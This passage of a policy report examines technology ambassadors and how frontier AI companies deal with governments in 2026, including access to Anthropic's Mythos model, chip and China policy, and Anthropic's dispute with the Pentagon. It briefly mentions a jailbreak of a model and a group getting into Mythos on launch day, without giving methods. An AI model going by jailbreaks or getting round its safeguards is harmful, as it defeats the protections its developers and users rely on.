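The office also has standing requests for companies. According to the 2024 strategy, Denmark wants them to protect children and consumers better, do more against disinformation, and explain how their algorithms work and what data they use. Engtoft Meldgaard gave other examples in an April 2024 article carried by Nordot, including work against online gender-based violence and cooperation with the US government against spyware.

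The ministry wants security companies to share what they know about attacks and attackers more quickly, partly so that governments can hold the attackers responsible. It believes that these companies are often the first to notice an attack, and that some know as much about attackers' technical habits as a major intelligence agency does. A private conversation could be especially useful when a company has evidence against a state but is unwilling to publish its conclusion, as Palo Alto Networks reportedly was with China.

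The war in Ukraine gave the ministry another reason to talk to companies. The ministry noted that companies had done a great deal for Ukraine's defence, but that there were "no guarantees" they would do so again. Its diplomats therefore remind companies of their role in other conflicts. These reminders are not binding, but a government that asks in peacetime at least learns which companies are likely to hesitate to help.

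### Other countries' envoys

Denmark's idea attracted foreign interest at once, though not always for the same purpose. CPH Post's *Denmark blazes digital ambassador trail* (2017) reported that Britain's Labour Party had promised a digital ambassador in its election manifesto. This ambassador would attract investment and help start-ups grow, which is closer to the work of a trade office. Labour lost the election, and a Conservative government later created a technology envoy.

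Countries have since organised the work in different ways:

| Model | Examples | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy in the San Francisco area | European Union (office opened in 2022) | Regular contact with companies' headquarters |
| Envoy in the capital | France and Australia (both from 2017), Kenya (2023) | Influence over the government's own policy, and UN work |
| Consulate with a technology brief | Britain (from 2020), Brazil | Low cost, and a recognised place in the host country's diplomatic system |

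Denmark's technology ambassador now works from Copenhagen, with a team in Palo Alto. Britain gave the title of technology envoy to its consul general in San Francisco, Joe White, a former entrepreneur and investor. Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, works from Nairobi and has spent much of his time on international AI policy. In that field, a country with few large technology companies may have more influence through coalitions than through visits to California.

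There is no agreed count of technology ambassadors, because their titles and duties vary so much. The closest proxy is attendance at the Cyber and Tech Retreat, which Denmark and Australia hold every year in Silicon Valley. More than 30 countries take part, according to *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the Danish foreign ministry's 2026 account of its own work. That number includes cyber ambassadors who rarely deal with companies, so fewer countries have an envoy like Denmark's. The Tony Blair Institute counts a country as having a technology-minded foreign policy if it has appointed an ambassador, created a team in the foreign ministry or written a strategy, so a government can qualify without ever meeting a company.

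The retreat is useful to small countries because a company finds it harder to ignore thirty governments whose diplomats know one another, or to tell each something different, than to do this to separate small countries. Denmark also offers officials from selected partner countries short fellowships in Silicon Valley so that they can use Denmark's contacts there. In 2024 it said it wanted closer ties on technology with Brazil, India and Kenya.

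The EU's office is unusual because the EU writes and enforces laws that the companies must obey. The office's first head, Gerard de Graaf, had worked at the European Commission on the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest ones. Companies that met him could learn how the Commission interpreted those laws, which is more valuable than what most national envoys can offer.

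### What Denmark says it has achieved

The Danish ministry claimed four main results in its 2024 strategy:

- It led the effort to give the EU a digital diplomacy of its own. All 27 member states supported this in July 2022, and the office in San Francisco was part of the decision.
- It persuaded NATO to pay more attention to new technology, which helped to bring a NATO programme for quantum companies to Denmark.
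- It started Tech for Democracy, a campaign that brought together more than 200 governments, companies and civil society groups and produced a joint pledge and more than ten working coalitions.
- It increased the exchange of information with companies about cyber threats and disinformation.

These activities are real, but the first two are successes with other governments. Denmark could have achieved them through its ordinary diplomats in Brussels, although it might not have thought of them without people who followed technology full time. Companies joined Tech for Democracy, but its partners and coalitions show effort, and the ministry does not report how much false information they removed or how many women they protected from harassment. The last claim is the closest to the post's original purpose but also the vaguest, since it mentions "targeted working initiatives" and gives no names.

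None of the four results involves a named company changing a product or policy because Denmark asked. Such cases may exist without being public, because companies often prefer to make concessions quietly and a diplomat who boasted about one might not get another. But when a company does change course, many governments, journalists and employees have usually been asking for the same thing, and nobody can tell which of them caused the change.

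Independent research so far deals more with Denmark's standing than with its effect on companies. *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026), an article in the Russian journal *Baltic Region*, treats the ambassador as a way for a small state to gain prominence. It lists the post's purposes as a stronger presence in international technology forums, foreign investment and openings for Danish firms. Denmark has clearly gained prominence. Officials elsewhere have copied the post, and Engtoft Meldgaard is the subject of a feature-length documentary, the Danish Film Institute's *Techplomacy* (2026). Prominence may help a small country build coalitions, but it would be a disappointing result if the aim was to change how platforms treat Danish children.

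A ministry could better test the value of a technology ambassador by recording what it asked of each company, when the company replied and what the company then did. It could compare the results with those of a similar country that had no envoy, and keep the record secret for a few years to protect the conversations. Without such a record, the case for the posts rests largely on the judgment of people who hold or fund them.

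### Do the visits flatter the companies?

Critics of the Danish post worried from the start about treating companies like countries. The ministry has encouraged the comparison, and still writes that the most influential technology companies have power that "rivals nation states". If governments talk this way, technology executives may come to expect negotiations on matters where governments would legislate for other businesses.

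The ministry replies in its strategy that setting the rules for technology "remains a political responsibility", and it describes its dialogue with companies as critical as well as constructive. This answers the worry about principle fairly well. Denmark has not offered any company immunity from Danish law or a vote on it, and has supported strict European rules for as long as it has had a technology ambassador.

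The conflict between holding companies to account and attracting their investment is harder to dismiss. Danish diplomats have instructions to do both, and a company choosing where to build a data centre can use that as leverage. Giving the two tasks to separate officials would help a little, though they would still report to the same government.

### Diplomats who join the industry

Both of Denmark's permanent ambassadors went straight from the post to technology companies. Klynge's move to Microsoft raises the more obvious problem, because Microsoft was one of the companies Samuelsen named when he created the job. There is no evidence that Klynge favoured Microsoft while in office. But an ambassador who might want a job at a technology company has a reason to avoid antagonising potential employers, and a company that hires a former ambassador learns how foreign ministries prepare for meetings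 with it.

Engtoft Meldgaard joined a Danish quantum business, a much smaller company that is unlikely to become the subject of a foreign policy dispute. But her former department contained the government's international quantum hub, whose duties included drawing attention to Danish quantum businesses.

Movement between government and industry has advantages too. The ministry says it needs people with experience in companies and research, and its Palo Alto advertisement invited applications from the technology sector. It would find fewer good candidates if they could never return to industry. A waiting period before an ambassador may lobby former colleagues, or join a company the office has dealt with, would reduce the risk while still allowing a return. The rule would be most useful for the ambassador and the deputies, who know the government's negotiating positions. Junior advisers on two-year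 contracts know less, and would probably not apply if the rule covered them.

### Talking or legislating

Technology ambassadors can make requests of companies but, unlike regulators, cannot penalize them. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. A company that has ignored a Danish diplomat for months will answer a formal letter from the Commission before its deadline.

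Denmark cannot write most of these rules alone. In the article carried by Nordot, Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation points out that member states have handed much of their power over digital policy to the EU. A company has little reason to bargain with a Danish ambassador over a rule that only the EU can change. Kurbalija describes cybersecurity as the one exception, but it is only a partial one, since the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states but the EU has also passed cybersecurity laws.

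The diplomats answer that dialogue was always meant to complement legislation, not replace it. The EU took years to write its law on platforms, and an official who talks to engineers every week may notice a new product's risks before a draft law is out of date. Companies know this too, and tell diplomats what they want governments to believe. How useful the early warning is depends on whether the envoy also talks to competitors, former employees and researchers, and whether officials in Copenhagen read the envoy's reports.

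Dialogue with companies is most useful on matters that no law governs. No European law obliges an American company to defend a country at war, publish its evidence against a foreign intelligence service or warn a ministry that it may soon have to close the ministry's accounts. The company can decide these matters itself, and a diplomat who knows the right executive may influence the decision. Once the US government has given the company an order, the executive can do little except explain it, and the diplomat has to negotiate with Washington instead.

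## AI companies dealing with foreign governments

Frontier AI companies employ people whose work resembles a diplomat's. They meet presidents and ministers, sign agreements with them and help decide which countries get a new model. Some of this work is ceremonial, and the work affects relations between states only when it changes what a government does.

### The companies' diplomats

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. The company put him in charge of policy, "strategic international engagement" and relations with governments worldwide, and said he would seek common cause with heads of state. Cuéllar had just stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution with scholars in 20 countries. He had also been a justice of California's Supreme Court, worked in three presidential administrations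 and served on a board that advises the State Department on foreign policy.

A foreign ministry might well have hired Cuéllar, but he reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, rather than to a government, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Much of his work is also domestic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, presents the appointment mainly as an attempt to manage Anthropic's strained relations with the US government.

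OpenAI divides its dealings with foreign governments between at least two people. Chris Lehane, who once worked in Bill Clinton's White House, is its head of global affairs. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, runs its OpenAI for Countries programme. Former politicians are useful to a company because they know how cabinets make decisions and can often reach the people who make them.

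Hiring former ministers is weak evidence that a company is a geopolitical actor, since banks and oil companies have done it for decades. AI companies differ from those firms more in what they have to offer. Their strongest models have become a security matter for governments, and the companies can withhold those models.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI announced its country programme in May 2025. Under the programme, the company offers to help a government build data centres on its own territory, adapt ChatGPT to the local language and public services, and set up a fund for start-ups. The partner country shares the cost. OpenAI also asked partners to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project in the United States.

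OpenAI presented its OpenAI for Countries programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", but the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without political parties. OpenAI and several other companies, including the Emirati firm G42, planned a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The site depends on American chips that need an export licence, so the companies could not have gone ahead against the US government's wishes. OpenAI said from the start that it was coordinating the programme with the US government. The programme is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's aims, and of the recognition that governments give it, than of its freedom to act independently.

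A local data centre gives the partner less independence than it may seem. It can keep citizens' data in the country, and it might keep working if someone cut the undersea cables. But OpenAI still owns the weights and can change the model or close an account.

### Two memoranda with Britain

AI companies and governments often sign memorandums of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. Britain signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July.

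Anthropic and Britain's technology ministry agreed to explore how the company's model, Claude, could improve public services. Anthropic also agreed to share what it was learning about how AI is used across the economy, and to keep working with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.

The OpenAI memorandum focuses more on investment. The company would explore putting money into British data centres and might expand its London office. The two sides would look for uses of AI in fields such as justice, defence and education, and OpenAI would share more technical information with the institute. The government promised little beyond helping to find these uses. The memorandum commits neither the government to buy anything nor OpenAI to spend a particular amount.

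Neither memorandum is legally binding, so Britain cannot sue OpenAI if the data centres are never built, and OpenAI has no claim if the ministries decide to use Google's models. The minister still gets an investment to announce, and the company gets to talk to departments that may become customers, though they would have to buy its products through normal procurement.

Anthropic gave Britain valuable access in the spring of 2026, when the AI Security Institute tested a model that EU governments could not use. The main reason was probably that the institute's staff could do work useful to the company, which few other governments had anyone able to do. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic probably mattered less, because it gave Britain no right to any model and the institute had been testing the company's models since before it was signed.

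### Who got Mythos

Anthropic unveiled that model, Mythos, on 7 April 2026. It had found thousands of unknown security flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public and instead gave selected organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the company explained, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now."

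Early access to such a model lets an organisation fix its own systems before attackers have anything similar. An intelligence agency could also use the model to find flaws in other countries' systems and keep them secret. Because Anthropic can limit or end a user's access at any time, a restricted model is an unusually flexible bargaining tool, but its value falls as competitors catch up.

By mid-May, access looked like this:

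| Organisation | What it could use | Known purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase | Mythos | Finding and fixing flaws |
| About 40 other organisations important to critical infrastructure | Mythos | Finding and fixing flaws |
| US National Security Agency | Mythos | Not public |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos | Evaluating the model |
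| EU governments and companies | Apparently no Mythos, but an offer of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defence by vetted specialists |

Europeans had some protection, because they got the same updates as everyone else when Apple or Microsoft fixed a flaw that Mythos had found. But European banks also run their own software, which no American company was going to check. Germany's central bank warned in April that European governments needed to request access to Mythos for the sake of their financial institutions. Several American banks were already arranging access.

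Anthropic discussed testing European banks for flaws that Mythos had found. But in early May it did not attend a European Parliament hearing on the model's risks, and a Dutch member called its absence "extremely worrying", according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable than Mythos at discovering flaws but was available to thousands of vetted defenders. In May, it offered European partners the newer GPT-5.5-Cyber. Osborne said that such tools should be available to Europe's "many defenders, not just the few". The European Commission welcomed the offer, and a spokesperson said that talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Tech Brew wrote that the offer was probably as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy. That may not have mattered to the Commission, which now had a second supplier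 to talk to. The offer also gave Anthropic a reason to speed up its own talks with the Commission.

Legislation may not get the EU what it wants. The AI Act was due to give the Commission the power, from August 2026, to demand access to the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its global revenue or €15 million. But this power is meant for officials evaluating a model, and it would not entitle a bank to use the model on its own software. It is also doubtful that the Act covers a model that its developer does not offer in the EU.

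Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos. It briefed American officials before the announcement, but nothing suggests that they drew up the list. By the end of the month, the company had less discretion. It wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, but an unnamed official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed the plan. The official cited the danger of misuse and a shortage of computing power that might have slowed the service for federal users such as the National Security Agency.

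The White House's second reason is, in effect, that a company's home state should have priority access. If Anthropic gives a European central bank access and the service slows down for an American intelligence agency, Anthropic has a dispute with Washington. An objection has less force than an order, but in June the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

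Some doubted that access to Mythos was worth so much. Stanislav Fort, the founder of a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This weakens the idea that Mythos was unique, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one in millions of lines of code. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought the people worried about its implications were right. Anthropic also did not fully control access, because a small group in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement.

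Mythos seems to have changed how governments behaved. When President Trump went to Beijing in May, AI was on the agenda of official US-China talks for the first time since 2024, and Tech Brew suggests that Mythos brought those talks forward. Other causes included American complaints that Chinese companies were copying American models. But European ministers and central bankers were also asking for access to a product that had not existed publicly a few weeks earlier, a stronger reaction than any meeting with an AI executive had produced.

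### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to any company, wherever it operates, that is majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or another restricted region. For example, a games studio in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Chinese company bought 51 percent of it.

Chhabra (2025), a member of Anthropic's policy staff, told the US Senate in December 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to have gone this far. He said AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first.

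The rule is good evidence that Anthropic used its own discretion, because American law did not require it and Anthropic's competitors chose differently. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars because of it. But Washington was likely to approve of the rule. A Chinese official reading Chhabra's testimony would have little reason to see Anthropic as independent of the US government, even though nobody in that government had given the company an order.

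Anthropic also had business reasons for the rule. A customer can ask a model millions of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Keeping Chinese-owned companies out makes this harder for some of Anthropic's competitors, though a determined user can still get access through an intermediary. According to *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described someone based in China who had used Claude for work on an undersea weapons system.

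### What Amodei wants on China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, gave his fullest account of how to treat China in an essay published on 12 September 2026. Its main subject was the speed of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

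1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and that they can verify compliance.

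China matters to the first two steps as well as the third. In Amodei's view, American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", allows. If the lead were a year, they could spend up to a year on safety before a Chinese project overtook them. He fears that such a project would either ignore the risk of losing control of AI or keep control and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

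In his essay about slowing down, Amodei also asks Washington to be tougher on China, because a longer American lead would allow more time for a slowdown. He wants the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. He also calls for action against smuggling, the use of data centres outside China to get round the restrictions, and unauthorised distillation. He believes these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Anthropic had made a similar case in May, in a paper on how democracies could stay ahead of China until 2028.

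Chinese commentators immediately attacked the essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst quoted in the *Global Times* article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold back its AI industry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The *Global Times* is a state newspaper and chose critics who agreed with it, but Xiao is right about the competition. A ban on distillation and a shortage of chips would both help Anthropic's business.

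Xiang's objection is only partly fair. Governments have often built up their strength against a rival while negotiating with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. But each aim makes the other harder to achieve. China would have to believe that an agreement to slow down was more than a way to keep it in second place, and Amodei has said publicly that he wants the American lead to grow.

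Others think Amodei relies too little on diplomacy. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation on the subject. He still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he mentioned international coordination only sparingly, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland, who works for a group that forecasts AI progress, believes that making AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on his estimate a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei's plan could work without Beijing if the safety work takes only a year or two, but if it takes a decade, tighter chip controls cannot extend the American lead enough.

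Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that the founder of a technology company should not make diplomatic recommendations for the United States, especially ones that inflame its relations with China. Executives have as much right as anyone to publish an opinion on foreign policy, and most of what Amodei asks for is ordinary lobbying, because only the US government can restrict the sale of chips. But excluding Chinese-owned customers was not lobbying, because he could do it without persuading any government.

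It is unclear whether the Chinese government responded to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Answering a chief executive's essay as if it were American policy would be a striking form of recognition. But the ministry was probably answering the US government, because the *Global Times* article that Stan cites describes a ministry statement made days before the essay appeared, in reply to American accusations about distillation.

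It would be just as hard to show that the essay changed American policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also called the lead over China critical, so if Washington tightens its controls, it may be doing what it already wanted to do.

### Evian and Deauville

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Evian, in the French Alps. President Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei sat next to the host, President Macron. Executives from Meta, Salesforce, the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere were also there.

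Altman met separately with many of the heads of state. He, Amodei and Alexandr Wang of Meta each posed for photographs with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit. Axios' *New global order* concluded that the companies were now "the equivalent of nation-states".

The executives' remarks were more modest. In private, Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards, provide expert and impartial analysis of risks, and help countries cooperate. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI, by which he meant democracies should stay united against authoritarian governments.

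Many of the leaders told Altman that they wanted the AI companies to be dependable partners. The request was awkward because only days earlier the US government had shown that it could take Anthropic's best models away from everyone. Altman acknowledged the problem, saying that OpenAI was an American company and would be subject to American law. He could not promise that the US government would let OpenAI keep serving France or Japan, however much the company wanted to.

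After the lunch, Lehane told reporters that common standards could be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", with the United States leading the process. Other democracies would help write safety rules and could count on getting the models in return. Such a deal would give OpenAI one set of rules to follow and fewer interruptions to its foreign sales. It would also leave Washington with much influence over who got access. Lehane's is the main public account of what the group discussed, since the other companies did not immediately respond to questions from Axios for *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

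According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), company executives had joined a formal session of the G7 summit only once before, at the French resort of Deauville in 2011, when the group still included Russia and was called the G8. President Sarkozy had invited internet executives, including Eric Schmidt of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, after a two-day forum in Paris.

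In 2011, technology executives mostly wanted governments to leave them alone. Schmidt warned against regulating the internet too early, and Zuckerberg argued that governments could not keep the parts they liked and control the rest. Sarkozy reminded the industry that governments were the legitimate representatives of the public. Government leaders then endorsed general, non-binding principles for the internet, including freedom of expression, privacy and the protection of intellectual property.

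At Evian, it was the executives who asked for international standards. They were also in a stronger position than the executives at Deauville had been. Anyone at Deauville could use Google or Facebook, but the executives at Evian decided, subject to Washington, which governments could use the most powerful models. Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, thought that the leaders knew little about recent developments in AI and that Mythos had shocked all of them. He expected the executives to tell Trump that they could not keep the United States secure or beat China without help from American allies. If so, the other six governments could use the companies to influence Washington.

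Governments and companies discussed a standards body at the lunch, according to Axios, but did not create one. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration on AI safety that followed in November, so the declaration was not the American-led arrangement that Hassabis and Lehane had described.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has urged the world's "middle powers" to claim a place at the geopolitical table. Newman, of the British think tank Chatham House, argues that private companies have got there first. She has a point about AI, because few middle powers have developers that can compete with the American and Chinese ones. Canada was a member of the Evian summit, however, while the companies attended one lunch as guests.

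### The dinner for Xi Jinping

Altman also attended Trump's White House state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, on 24 September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (2026). The official guest list in ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) includes OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, and the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, as well as the heads of Boeing, Pfizer and several large banks.

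Trump and Xi discussed AI, trade and Taiwan during the visit, but before the dinner. Officials had planned only minor agreements on energy, farm goods and fentanyl policing, according to The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). Nothing suggests that Altman negotiated with Xi or that either government changed its policy because he was there. He came as Trump's guest, and OpenAI, which does not offer its services in China, had much less business to discuss with Xi than Apple did.

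## Whether AI companies have a foreign policy of their own

A company has a foreign policy only if it pursues its own aims towards other states and can continue to do so when its home government disagrees. Altman could attend a state dinner for Xi Jinping without having a policy towards China. In 2026 the US government clashed with Anthropic twice, first over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models and then over which foreigners could use them. Both disputes are documented in detail in public records.

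### The argument in five steps

The case for saying that frontier AI companies have a foreign policy runs as follows:

1. A body has a foreign policy of its own if it has the aims, means, recognition and discretion of a geopolitical actor.
2. Frontier AI companies have aims towards foreign states.
3. They control something that those states want.
4. Governments treat them as counterparts.
5. They can act against their home state's wishes.

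A critic could call the definition too broad, since it would include many of the oil companies that have bargained with foreign rulers for a century. But the argument does not require AI companies to be the first companies with a foreign policy. A better objection is that a company might meet all four conditions in one week and never again, while a policy has to be sustained over time. Anthropic has sustained its policy on China. It extended its ban on Chinese users to Chinese-owned businesses in September 2025, and a year later Amodei was still pressing for tighter chip controls.

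Sceptics also regard the companies' aims as sales plans. OpenAI wants governments to buy its products, and Anthropic's ban hampers some of its competitors. But the ban also costs Anthropic revenue, and some of its aims would not obviously increase sales. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause in AI development, which the Trump administration would not accept. OpenAI's aims abroad are harder to separate from its sales.

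The companies' means may not last. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that models with published weights have made up much of the gap with closed models on tests of hacking ability, although they still do worse on the hardest tasks. A skilled operator with good tools can also do a lot with a weaker model. But a lead of a few months matters a great deal when attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws, and European central bankers did not want to wait for competitors to catch up with Mythos. A company can also renew its lead with its next model.

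The EU's experience is the best reason to doubt that AI companies are real counterparts. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later because of an American order. European officials had negotiated with a company that could not guarantee its offer. They still needed to negotiate with it, because the EU would also have got nothing if Washington had approved and Anthropic had refused. A foreign government that wants a restricted American model needs the company to agree and Washington not to object.

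Most of the disagreement is therefore about discretion.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The version for national security work had fewer restrictions than the public one. Its terms allowed agencies to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that attack people without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

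In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal weapons and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

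On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national security. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger or as indispensable. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

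The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do business with the company, even on unrelated work. No American company had received the label before. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth's department formally applied the label in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

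Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The 2010 law at issue there concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's own conduct counted against it. The day after the formal decision, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Other agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos.

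Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the company's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also held that balancing the risks of such technology was a job for the president and the secretary.

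Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of contract terms that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts took different views of whether Anthropic could switch Claude off during a war. In the California case, no one disputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The majority in Washington replied that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and that Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves. Both points are correct, so Anthropic has a great deal of power over the next model it supplies to a customer that runs its own copy, though none over the model already in use.

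The latest ruling, in September, leaves the label under the 2018 law in force, while Judge Lin's decision set aside the other label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

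### Was the refusal a foreign policy?

Anthropic knew what the US government wanted and what the penalty for refusing would be, and it still refused. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few events in the history of these companies are better evidence of their discretion. Google's decision to give up its Pentagon targeting work in 2018 is weaker evidence, because nobody threatened to stop other companies from trading with it.

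The refusal is much weaker evidence of a foreign policy. The limit on surveillance protected Americans. The limit on autonomous weapons could have affected other countries, but Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who made no such demands. Anthropic was also willing to help the United States against foreign states. Chatham House notes that the company's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

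One episode came closer to showing an AI company with its own foreign policy. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that such questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Anthropic would certainly have had a foreign policy if it had tried to stop its home state from seizing a foreign president, but by its own account it did not try.

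Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also had to stop its contractors from buying Claude for work such as payroll.

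The government has since made such refusals less likely to matter. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had no comparable choice in June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export", so the order covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Paris, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

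Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

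Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it and called it a misunderstanding. The company did not deny that the government should have such a power, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent procedure for blocking unsafe models, and complained that this order had not followed one.

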